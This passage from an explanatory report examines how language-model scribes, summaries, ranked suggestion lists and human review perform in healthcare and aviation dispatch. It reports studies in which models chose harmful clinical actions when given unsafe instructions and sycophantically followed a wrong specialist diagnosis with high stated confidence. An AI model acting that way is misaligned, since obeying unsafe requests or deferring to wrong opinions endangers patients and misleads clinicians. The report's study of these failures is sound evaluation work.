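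In these comparisons, experts often found the models' summaries as good as physicians', though the models tended to leave more out. Physicians' summaries also contain errors, so a hospital should judge a tool against the summaries its staff write now rather than against a perfect record.

### Time saved, accuracy and patients' health

Note-drafting tools, often called AI scribes or ambient voice technology, record a consultation, transcribe it and use a language model to write the note. Hospitals mostly buy them to save time, and most trials have measured time or workload.

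The systematic review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* found 13 studies of these tools, and the best evidence came from two randomised trials among them. In one, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual way of working. Physicians given either product reported a significantly lower task load.

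The evidence on documentation time is weaker. Across the studies the review pooled, the average saving was 0.24 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from a saving of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61, so the true effect could be a large saving, no saving or more time spent.

*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* lists three randomised trials, which may overlap with those in the systematic review. In one, time spent on notes fell by about 9.5%, but the tools made clinically significant errors that physicians had to correct. Another found less exhaustion and disengagement, and the third found less burnout and shorter note times. If a note normally takes six minutes, a 9.5% saving is 34 seconds, and a careful search for omissions could easily take that long.

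Studies without random assignment or outside normal practice report larger effects:

- In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation, documentation time fell by 69.1%, but the length of the whole encounter did not change significantly.
- A small Welsh trial, which Nation.Cymru's *AI cuts time spent writing clinic letters by 70%* describes, found a 54% saving on discharge letters as well. The team hopes for more accurate records but has not shown them.
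- In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. There was no control group, so other changes could explain part of the fall.

Doctors may make fewer mistakes when they are less exhausted, and they can watch the patient when they aren't typing. Both could plausibly improve safety, but researchers would have to measure these benefits separately. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, which finds that researchers know something about how much time is saved but very little about what that time makes possible. If managers fill the time with more appointments, doctors will also have more notes to check.

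### Errors in patients' records

Healthwatch England, which represents patients, collected several examples of these kinds of error from live use. Pplware's *IA que transcreve consultas médicas está a trocar nomes de medicamentos* retells them from the Guardian. One patient read in her summary that she had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage associated with multiple sclerosis, but her scan had shown "null demyelination", meaning none. In another case, a tool replaced a prescribed drug with one with a similar name. A third patient's letter left out the need to ask the family doctor to renew a migraine prescription.

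Patients discovered the first two errors, which they could recognise because they had been at the consultation and knew their own health. But a patient who doesn't know that an instruction existed can't notice that the summary left it out. Complaints will therefore probably reveal more fabrications than omissions, and a hospital that counts only complaints will underestimate omissions.

Crooks and Liars (2026), a political blog, reports that Ontario's auditor general found invented referrals, wrong drug names and missing details about mental health in the output of tools the province had recommended.

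Some information never reaches the language model. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports experts' concern about lossy compression, which discards sound that the software treats as non-essential. The recording also leaves out facial expressions and gestures. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh (2026) warn that patients' stories can get lost. According to ICT&health's *AI-scribes missen mogelijk het verhaal van de patiënt*, their review of 27 publications also mentions clinicians who didn't recognise their own AI-written notes or remembered a patient less well at the next visit. If using the tool weakens the doctor's memory of the consultation, omissions become harder to catch, because that memory is the best available check for them.

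### Summaries of aviation incident reports

Pilots, mechanics and controllers in the United States can report incidents to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Analysts read each report's narrative and add a short synopsis. In *Large Language Models for Aviation Safety*, Basil trained two small, older models, T5-Base and BART, to write the synopsis. The dataset had 1,107 reports from 2018 to 2024, with narratives of about 296 words and synopses of about 23.

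Basil scored the results by their overlap with the human synopses. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. T5-Base scored 0.357 and BART 0.300. A second score uses embeddings to compare the meanings of the two texts. The models were almost equal on this score, at 0.610 and 0.602.

In one example, similarity scores did not reflect errors that matter for safety. The crew of a Boeing 737-700 noticed falling oil quantity during cruise, diverted, and eventually shut down an engine. Both BART and T5-Base left out the diversion, and BART also misidentified the aircraft as a 737-800. Yet BART's sentence scored 0.865 for similarity, higher than the 0.842 for T5-Base, which had the right aircraft. An analyst searching either model's summaries for diversions would miss this flight.

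Omissions matter less when they are random and the analyst is counting common events. If the summaries keep a random 80% of diversions, a doubling of diversions will still show up as a doubling. But if a model tends to leave out the diversion whenever it mentions an engine shutdown, diversions involving shutdowns can disappear from the analysis. Even a random omission can matter when a fault is new, because there may be only one report of it.

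BART also accepted at most 1,024 tokens, so Basil had to cut off 47 of the narratives. The summaries could not cover anything after the cut, and the outcome often comes at the end of a narrative. Current models accept far longer texts, but a program that assembles the prompt can still cut a document without the reader knowing. Comparing the number of words sent with the number in the source would detect this.

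*Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) describes language models as promising for a first sorting or summary of safety material, but not for decisions without a verification mechanism, because an engineer can't trace a model's recommendation to its source. For incident reports, this means keeping every summary attached to its narrative and searching the narratives.

### Designs that make omissions easier to find

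When a summary has fixed headings, an omission appears as "not mentioned" under a heading, and a reader can check that against the source. If the dispatcher's summary says "nothing in the log" under a fuel heading, the reader can search the log for "fuel". Asgari and colleagues improved a structured format over several experiments by adding writing rules, asking for important negative findings, and finally restricting the note to four headings. Major omissions fell from 61 to 0, minor ones from 130 to 54, and fabrications from 4 to 3.

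These results are encouraging but cover only 25 notes per experiment. Even if none of the 25 has a major omission, up to about 11% of all such notes could still have one. The researchers also refined the prompts on the same consultations they used for comparison, so results might be worse on new consultations. Headings don't prevent the model from leaving a detail out of a section it has otherwise filled in.

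**Ordinary code can copy required items into the summary.** In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, a German test with 25 summaries, the model got the patient's age wrong in a third of them. The researchers' remedy was to have a program calculate the age beforehand. The same approach works for allergies, current medication and open faults if they are already in structured fields. If code reliably copies 12 of the dispatcher's 20 important facts and the model has a 98% chance of keeping each of the other eight, the chance of a complete summary rises from 67% to 85%.

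A link from each summary sentence to its source helps readers find fabrications, as citations do in a search tool. Links from the source to the summary help them find omissions. Asgari and colleagues built a screen for their annotators that works from either document, highlighting the closest matching sentences in the other. A tool for the dispatcher could list the log entries that no sentence in the summary refers to. Reading 25 such entries, for example, would take less time than reading all 60. But the list would leave out any entry that the model had used only in part, so the dispatcher could still miss the fuel trucks if they came at the end of an entry about catering.

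Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest grouping the material a summary leaves out, so that a reader can dismiss whole groups, such as greetings, and notice one that belongs in the summary. They also consider a second summary covering the omitted material, but warn that the system may be confidently wrong about that too.

Adding a step that seems careful can make summaries less accurate. When the model had to extract facts before writing, it made 47 major omissions and 25 major fabrications, compared with 24 and 4 in an earlier experiment with a structured prompt. Only the sentence-by-sentence count showed this increase.

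### What the NHS requires of note-drafting tools

Version 2 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* treated summarisation by generative AI as likely to make a product a medical device. On 29 July 2026 the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which instead classifies a product by its intended purpose.

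Under this guidance, a tool that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, nor is one that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record. A tool is a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it saves its notes and orders tests without review. Even a plain summarising tool becomes a device if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis.

The Royal College of Physicians objects that these tools judge what is important enough to include, which can influence decisions about care. It also fears that responsibility for omissions will fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospitals. The MHRA's position is strongest for a short consultation, where the doctor was present and can correct the note from memory. It is weaker for a discharge summary, because the doctor who signs it may not have seen the patient every day of the stay. The guidance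 treats both the same as long as a clinician reviews the draft.

Tools outside device regulation still have to meet other conditions. In NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, hospital boards are told to make sure of the following:

- Users review, validate and approve the output before anyone relies on it for patient care.
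- Staff receive training on the tool's limits, and the organisation considers automation bias as a risk.
- Staff know how to report incidents, and the organisation monitors risks and results.
- Contracts give the organisation rights to audit the supplier and to deal with changes, including updates of the AI model.
- The organisation checks whether new functions turn the tool into a medical device.

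The law firm Bird & Bird adds that England's clinical safety standards apply whether or not a tool is a medical device. Suppliers must verify that their product is safe, and NHS organisations must keep a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan.

Requiring clinicians to review AI-written summaries does not guarantee that errors are corrected. Fortune (2025) reported a case in which false information from such a summary entered an NHS patient's record, although the rules required a clinician to check it first. In August 2026 England's health safety investigators opened an inquiry into hospitals' use of ambient voice technology. According to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026), they found that adoption was accelerating while the safety implications were not fully understood, and that routes for reporting incidents were immature.

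The joint letter sets no maximum rate for fabrications or omissions, so each hospital has to decide what rate it will accept and measure its own. An audit for omissions needs the recording or at least the transcript, but most of these tools delete the recording after a set period, as the American physician Mara Gordon explains in *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026). Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* mentions that monitoring a tool's performance can justify keeping such material. A hospital could keep a random sample of recordings for a limited time, with patients' knowledge, and have clinicians compare them with the approved notes.

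## Do ranked suggestions improve decisions?

Like a summary, a ranked list can leave out something important without showing that anything is missing. It also puts one option first, which makes that option easy to accept. In the trials so far, models helped doctors think of more possible diagnoses and helped clinic staff write better notes, but researchers have not shown that patients did better as a result.

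### From candidates to a list

Building a ranked list takes four steps:

1. A program retrieves candidates from a database, such as every airport within range, or a model generates them, as with possible diagnoses.
2. Ordinary code removes candidates that a rule forbids, such as airports whose forecast weather is below the minimum.
3. A model or a formula puts the rest in order, and the program usually shows only the first few.
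4. The model adds a reason to each option, ideally with a link to the data behind it.

Candidates retrieved from a database are as complete as the database, but those a model generates may all be variations on one idea, which leaves the user with less choice than the length of the list suggests. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models*, an older study, tested Bard, Claude 2 and GPT-4 on 104 complex cases. On average, 2.4 to 2.7 of a model's suggestions for a case belonged to the same chapter of the international classification of diseases, but only 1.2 to 1.4 belonged to the chapter containing the right diagnosis.

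Code should do the filtering because a person can easily miss a forbidden option that comes with a good reason. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* warns that clinical models often give unsafe recommendations that are difficult to detect without systematic review. But the filter relies on the parser's data, so if the parser has wrongly recorded Dunning as closed, the filter will remove it. Showing the removed airports below the list, each with the rule that excluded it, would give the dispatcher a chance to notice the error.

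A model's ranking depends on the information it has about the situation. *Comparative Analysis of Human and Independent Large Language Model (LLM) Perspectives* (Course, La Coss and colleagues, 2026) compared how four aviation security experts and ten models ranked the ten most critical cyber threats to commercial aviation. The experts gave priority to interference with navigation, weak points where systems connect, and links from suppliers and cloud services to aircraft. The models put more emphasis on generic threats to office-type IT. Four experts are too few to establish which ranking is right, and the models date from May 2025 or earlier. The models received only a general question with no facts about any airline, so it is unsurprising that their rankings were generic. A dispatcher's tool therefore has to include the day's notices, weather and fuel situation in the prompt.

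### Top-k recall and the choice of an airport

Top-k recall is the share of cases in which the right option is among the first *k* suggestions. If the best airport is among the first three in 92 of 100 test cases, top-3 recall is 92%. Someone, such as a panel of experienced dispatchers, has to decide which option was right in each test case.

Recall figures also depend heavily on the test cases. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* reviewed 30 studies, in which the best model's accuracy for the main diagnosis ranged from 25% to 97.8%. An airline therefore can't assume that a supplier's recall figure will hold for its own cases.

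Only three airports are within reach in the invented example, so a list of three can't omit the right one unless the filter removed it. Suppose instead that a flight has a dozen possible alternates and the tool shows three. The list includes the right airport in 92% of cases (top-3 recall), and dispatchers always choose it when they see it. When it is missing, they find it only a quarter of the time, because the list has narrowed their search. Overall, they choose wrongly in 6% of cases (8% × 0.75). If the same dispatchers choose wrongly in 5% of cases without the tool, the list increases their error rate.

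With *R* for top-k recall and *s* for the share of missing options that people find anyway,

error rate = (1 − *R*) × (1 − *s*)

At 92% recall, the error rate falls below 5% only if dispatchers find more than 37.5% of the missing options. If they continue to find 25%, recall would have to exceed about 93.3%. Raising recall by about 1.3 percentage points would therefore reduce errors as much as raising the share of missing options that dispatchers find by 12.5 points.

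It is optimistic to assume that people always pick the right option when they see it. If dispatchers pass over it in 2% of those cases, the error rate rises to 7.8%, and they would have to find more than 60% of the right options missing from the list to break even. A longer list raises recall, but it takes longer to read and gives people more wrong options to choose from.

The list's effect also depends on which cases the model misses, because those may be hard for people too. Suppose unaided dispatchers get 40% of those cases wrong, which accounts for 3.2 of their 5 percentage points of error. The list then eliminates the other 1.8 points but raises the 3.2 to 6, so the overall error rate rises from 5% to 6%. Recall alone doesn't measure this effect, so the airline has to compare dispatchers with and without the list on the same kinds of flights.

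### When can a model's confidence set the order?

Models will readily give a confidence percentage for each option, and sorting by confidence is an obvious way to rank them. The percentages are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the options given 80% confidence are correct.

A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes an experiment with five current models in which some prompts presented a wrong diagnosis as a specialist's opinion. Under those prompts, accuracy was 35.5% but average confidence was about 77%. Confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so ranking suggestions by it would be little better than ordering them at random. At Amazon Pharmacy, a model also gave misleadingly high confidence scores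 for the difficult prescriptions.

If a model is overconfident by the same amount for every option, the order stays correct, but a cut-off such as "show only options above 70%" can let through options that are less likely than that to be right. If the overconfidence varies, the order can be wrong. Suppose the model gives 80% for Dunning, which has a partial closure, and 70% for Calloway, which has only ordinary notices. If past records show that its 80% estimates are right only half the time for airports with partial closures, while its 70% estimates are accurate for airports with ordinary notices, Calloway should come first.

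To calibrate the model's confidence scores, the airline can group past suggestions by stated confidence and type of notice, calculate the share of each group that was correct, and use that share in place of the model's score. With 200 past suggestions in a group and a true rate of 70%, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so a two-point difference between airports could easily be due to chance. The airline has to recalculate these shares when it changes models.

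### How unsafe instructions affect the choice

Whoever writes the prompt can also influence which option a model prefers. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested this at Mount Sinai in New York in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, released as a preprint in March 2026 and published after peer review in Communications Medicine that September.

The researchers gave 20 models cases in which someone asks for something unsafe, such as skipping a patient's follow-up blood tests to reduce workload. The models chose among four actions, two potentially harmful and two safe. Of the 601 cases, 501 were variants of 50 invented templates, and 100 came from real discharge recommendations with an added unsafe request. Some prompts were neutral, while others applied pressure, such as an order from a superior or a claim that colleagues had already complied. Some also included a short reminder to verify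 or escalate if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety. The researchers ran each combination ten times, producing more than 10 million outputs.

| Cases | Harmful choices without reminder | Harmful choices with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Based on real discharge recommendations | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All | 16.6% | 10.1% |

According to Market Business News, the reminder reduced harmful choices in 19 of the 20 models. The overall rates depend on the mix of cases, five in six of which were invented. If half had come from real recommendations, the rates would have been about 29% and 16%.

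Pressure had a small effect. Without the reminder, harmful choices rose from 14.3% under neutral prompts to 16.0% under orders from a superior. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites the study as showing that social pressure raised the rate from 9.6% to 16%, but the preprint gives both figures for orders from a superior, 9.6% with the reminder and 16.0% without it.

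In 80.4% of the groups of ten repeated runs, the model's answers all fell into one response category. In some of the other groups, the model switched between safe and harmful actions, so a single safe answer during testing is weak evidence of safety. The 80.4% would also include any group in which the model chose the harmful action all ten times, because it measures only consistency.

The study does not estimate the risk in deployed systems, as the published paper states. Every case contained an unsafe request, whereas most hospital requests are presumably safe. The models answered multiple-choice questions outside any clinical software.

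The main lesson for ranked lists is that a reminder in the prompt can't replace the filter, because the wording of a request can't bring back a forbidden option that code removed before the model saw the candidates. But many of the harmful actions in the study would be hard to write a rule for. Cancelling a blood test can be right for one patient and dangerous for another, so a person still has to judge the request.

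### Difficult diagnoses

Clinicians routinely write a ranked list of possible diagnoses, called a differential diagnosis. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AMIE, a Google model adapted for diagnostic reasoning, helps them write better ones. The test used 302 puzzling case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine.

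Two clinicians read each case and each wrote their own list. One then revised their list with search engines and medical reference works, and the other could also ask AMIE questions.

| | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis in first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.4% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.7% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

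Compared with search, access to AMIE raised the share of cases with the right diagnosis in the top ten by seven percentage points, but raised the share with it listed first by less than one point. Most of the benefit came from thinking of more possibilities, which is valuable when a doctor can order tests to decide between them and less so when someone must act on the first item immediately.

Clinicians using AMIE added the right diagnosis to their list in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. With search, they added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. They took about seven minutes per case with either tool.

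AMIE alone still did better than clinicians who used it, even though the clinicians also saw the images and tables and AMIE received only text. This contradicts the airport calculation's assumption that people always pick a right option when the model can produce one. Part of the gap may come from the chat format, because clinicians asked roughly three questions per case and may never have seen AMIE's full list. McDuff and colleagues are cautious about applying the results to ordinary care, because these cases are diagnostic puzzles and listing possible diagnoses is only part of a doctor's work.

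### Ordered lists, single answers and unordered lists

Seeing a list of alternatives made radiologists more likely to accept a wrong first answer in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The researchers asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and images. A control group had no help, while the others saw output from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats.

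| Format | Accuracy of the model's output | Radiologists' gain over no help (percentage points) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Ordered list of five, with short reasons | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% for the first item |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

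In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but not first. Radiologists who saw a wrong diagnosis listed first mostly followed it. Perhaps the alternatives below made it look as if it had already been compared with them and judged more likely, though the experiment didn't test why radiologists followed it.

Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain, but this doesn't prove that it is the best way to present the same advice, because the prompt that asked for reasoning also led the model to more right answers than the prompt that asked for a list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists with the list reached 95.8% accuracy and those with the reasoning 94.0%. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the output was correct, still favoured the reasoning. The formats also made errors on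 different cases, and there were at most seven wrong first items, so one or two persuasive errors could have changed the last column considerably.

None of the groups saw an unranked list, such as an alphabetical one. Without a ranking, a wrong first item would lose the advantage of its position, but radiologists would also lose useful information when the ranking is good. In this experiment, the first item was right in 13 cases and a lower item was right in three. An unranked list would have helped only if radiologists gained more correct diagnoses in those three cases than they lost in the 13. An airline could test this by showing some dispatchers the same three airports in alphabetical order. If their choices hardly differ from those made with the ranked list, position has little influence.

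### Alerts after the person has written a plan

A tool can also show nothing until the person has made a decision and then point out a possible mistake. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses one called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship but are not doctors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works.

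Each time a clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, GPT-4o checks the notes so far. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks moderate concerns that the clinician can choose to read. Red marks safety-critical problems, which the clinician has to acknowledge in a pop-up before continuing, but the clinician may leave the plan unchanged.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing and thresholds right. It first ran the check when a patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. At first, red alerts also appeared too often for missing details of a patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold to keep clinicians from ignoring the alerts.

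The 2025 study covered almost 40,000 visits. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians the tool, and 108 doctors graded the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Those figures come from the period after Penda started coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made only 4.3% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its staff were co-authors.

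The grades also show how well the colours ranked the risk.

| Colour of the last check | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in ordering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours gave a sensible order for diagnosis and treatment but were useless for tests. Graders judged that a third of the treatment plans with a green tick contained an error, though they agreed only moderately better than chance on what counted as one.

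Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinics and clinicians, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so the difference was not statistically significant. Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool.

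These results are compatible because most primary care patients recover within two weeks whatever the clinician writes, so even a real reduction in errors may hardly affect the failure rate. Preventing a rare but serious error can still matter a great deal to one family. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinical officer who says that without the tool she would have sent home a child whose diagnosis a specialist later confirmed.

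Clinicians also often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Subtracting every case with doubtful advice and every case of full compliance still leaves at least 439 in which clinicians did not fully follow acceptable advice and, in the experts' view, had no good reason.

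Better notes may not mean better decisions. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a model's feedback at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a plan for each of 660 patients, read the model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated each patient and, for 491 of them, compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

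The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and were happy with the feedback. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones.

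One reason is that the model had only the health worker's notes, so its feedback couldn't account for symptoms the worker never asked about. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had noted, its advice improved, but not nearly enough to close the gap. The health workers also knew that their plans would not determine the patients' treatment, so they may have weighed the advice less carefully than usual.

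### Who should give their view first?

Participants in the McDuff and Abaluck studies gave their own view before seeing the model's, while the radiologists in Spitzer's study received the model's output with the case. None of these studies randomly varied the order while keeping the advice the same, so they can't show which order is better. The argument for letting the person go first is that they search all the options before a list narrows their view, and that their answer shows what they would have done without the tool.

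Suppose a dispatcher with a dozen possible alternates enters a choice first, and the program shows the model's three airports only if that choice isn't among them. If the dispatcher is right on 95% of flights and the model's list omits the right airport on 8% of those, the program interrupts a correct choice on 7.6% of all flights. If 60% of the dispatcher's wrong choices are also missing from the list, the program flags a real mistake on 3% of all flights, so about 72% of its alerts are false.

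If dispatchers correct two thirds of the mistakes that the program flags, their error rate falls by two percentage points. They lose some of that gain whenever they abandon a correct choice because of a false alert. If this happens in 10% of false alerts, the final error rate is about 3.8%, compared with 6% when the list comes first. If it happens in more than 26%, they would make fewer errors without the tool.

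These figures are invented. The design saves no time because dispatchers do the whole task before seeing any advice. An airline that wants faster planning would prefer to show the list first, but the list would then need much higher recall. The airline could also keep asking dispatchers to choose unaided on a random sample of flights, to measure how often they find an airport that the list would have left out.

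## How many errors does human review catch?

In the invented example, the dispatcher is the last check on every parsed notice, cited answer, summary and ranked list. Experiments suggest that human review is a weaker check than many rule-makers assume. In several experiments, reviewers caught only about a third of the wrong outputs. They did much better with common, easily recognised errors, but they also changed some correct outputs.

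### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the share of outputs the model gets wrong, *k* the share of those errors the reviewer catches and corrects, and *b* the share of correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong, for example by changing a closing time from UTC to local time.

errors left = *e*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *e*)*b*

Suppose a model parses 10,000 notices and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects 60% of the errors but introduces errors into 0.5% of the correct outputs. The reviewer therefore corrects 120 of the 200 wrong outputs, leaving 80, and introduces errors into 49 of the 9,800 correct ones. That makes 129 wrong outputs, or 1.29%, so review reduces the number of errors by only about a third, even though the reviewer caught 60% of the original ones.

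The same reviewer is less useful with a better model. If the model gets 0.5% of the notices wrong, the reviewer misses 20 of its 50 errors and adds about 50 new ones, which leaves about 70. With these values of *k* and *b*, review adds more errors than it removes once the model's error rate falls below about 0.83%.

This count treats all errors as equal. If the reviewer mostly catches wrong runways, and the errors the reviewer introduces are mostly misspelled place names, review is worth having at much lower error rates. An airline therefore needs to know how serious the caught and introduced errors are, as well as how many there are.

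Few studies measure *b*, but people do reject good advice. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians using one type of AI system trusted an incorrect output in 67 cases and distrusted a correct one in 37.

### Rare errors, high volume and little time

At an error rate of 2%, a dispatcher who spends ten seconds on each notice encounters an error about every eight minutes. At 0.1%, the average time between errors is nearly three hours. By then the dispatcher has correctly accepted hundreds of notices in a row, so looking closely at the next one seems pointless. A better model can therefore lower *k* as well as *e*.

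The number of notices affects the catch rate more directly. Checking 2,000 notices at ten seconds each takes more than five and a half hours. A dispatcher with two hours can check only 720 at that rate. If careful checking catches 90% of errors and the rest of the notices go unread, *k*, the share of all errors caught, is about 32%. The dispatcher could instead spend 3.6 seconds on every notice, but that is barely enough time to read a long one.

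*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. It adds that hospitals can reduce the bias but can't reliably remove it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify, which is a problem for anyone checking a summary for omissions.

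### Nurses and a wrong prediction

Morey, Rayo and Woods tested how people respond to good and bad advice in a 2025 npj Digital Medicine study. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the experiment. In a simulation of remote monitoring, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each judged ten patient cases. The advice came from a system that predicted emergencies from patient data, not from a language model.

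Every case came with a display of vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Participants worked under four conditions:

- no help from AI
- a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency care soon
- notes marking the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the percentage and the notes

Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. The most inaccurate predictions reduced it by more than 100%, so participants presumably worried more about the stable patients than about those in danger.

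The notes had very little influence, even when the data they marked did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it overwhelmed any effect the notes had. ICT&health reports that wrong advice strongly swayed the licensed nurses too, though 12 nurses are too few to compare precisely with the students.

How far the result applies to language models is uncertain. A paragraph of text gives the reader more to check than a red bar does, but it can also contain persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. For both kinds of tool, the researchers recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. A trial with only good outputs can't measure *k*.

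### Planted errors in advice to physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group was given the original recommendations, and the other was given a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

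| | Sound advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

Only three of the six cases contained an error. If all the harm came from those three, the physicians' reasoning scores on them fell by about 28 points. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

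The trial had no group without the model, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have unaided. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, physicians scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% with conventional resources. The 42.6% is well below the 73.3% that physicians scored with flawed advice, but the cases or the grading probably differed between the trials, because the groups with unaltered advice also scored very differently.

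Experience somewhat helps reviewers catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These suggestions didn't come from a language model, and a product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably soon lose its users' trust.

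### Drafted replies to patients

Many health systems let a language model draft answers to the messages that patients send through online portals. Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians check such drafts, also in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation. Four drafts had serious errors:

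- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach virus for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the tool. If reviewers of the 10,000 notices did no better, 1.82% of the notices would still be wrong after review, down from 2%.

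Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent a faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital therefore can't treat an edit as proof of careful review, because the doctor may have changed only the greeting.

The test was small, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live use, clinicians rarely used the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used, and that time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a larger study, based on 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, and warns that mistakes in drafts can slow doctors down.

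### Measuring both kinds of reviewer error

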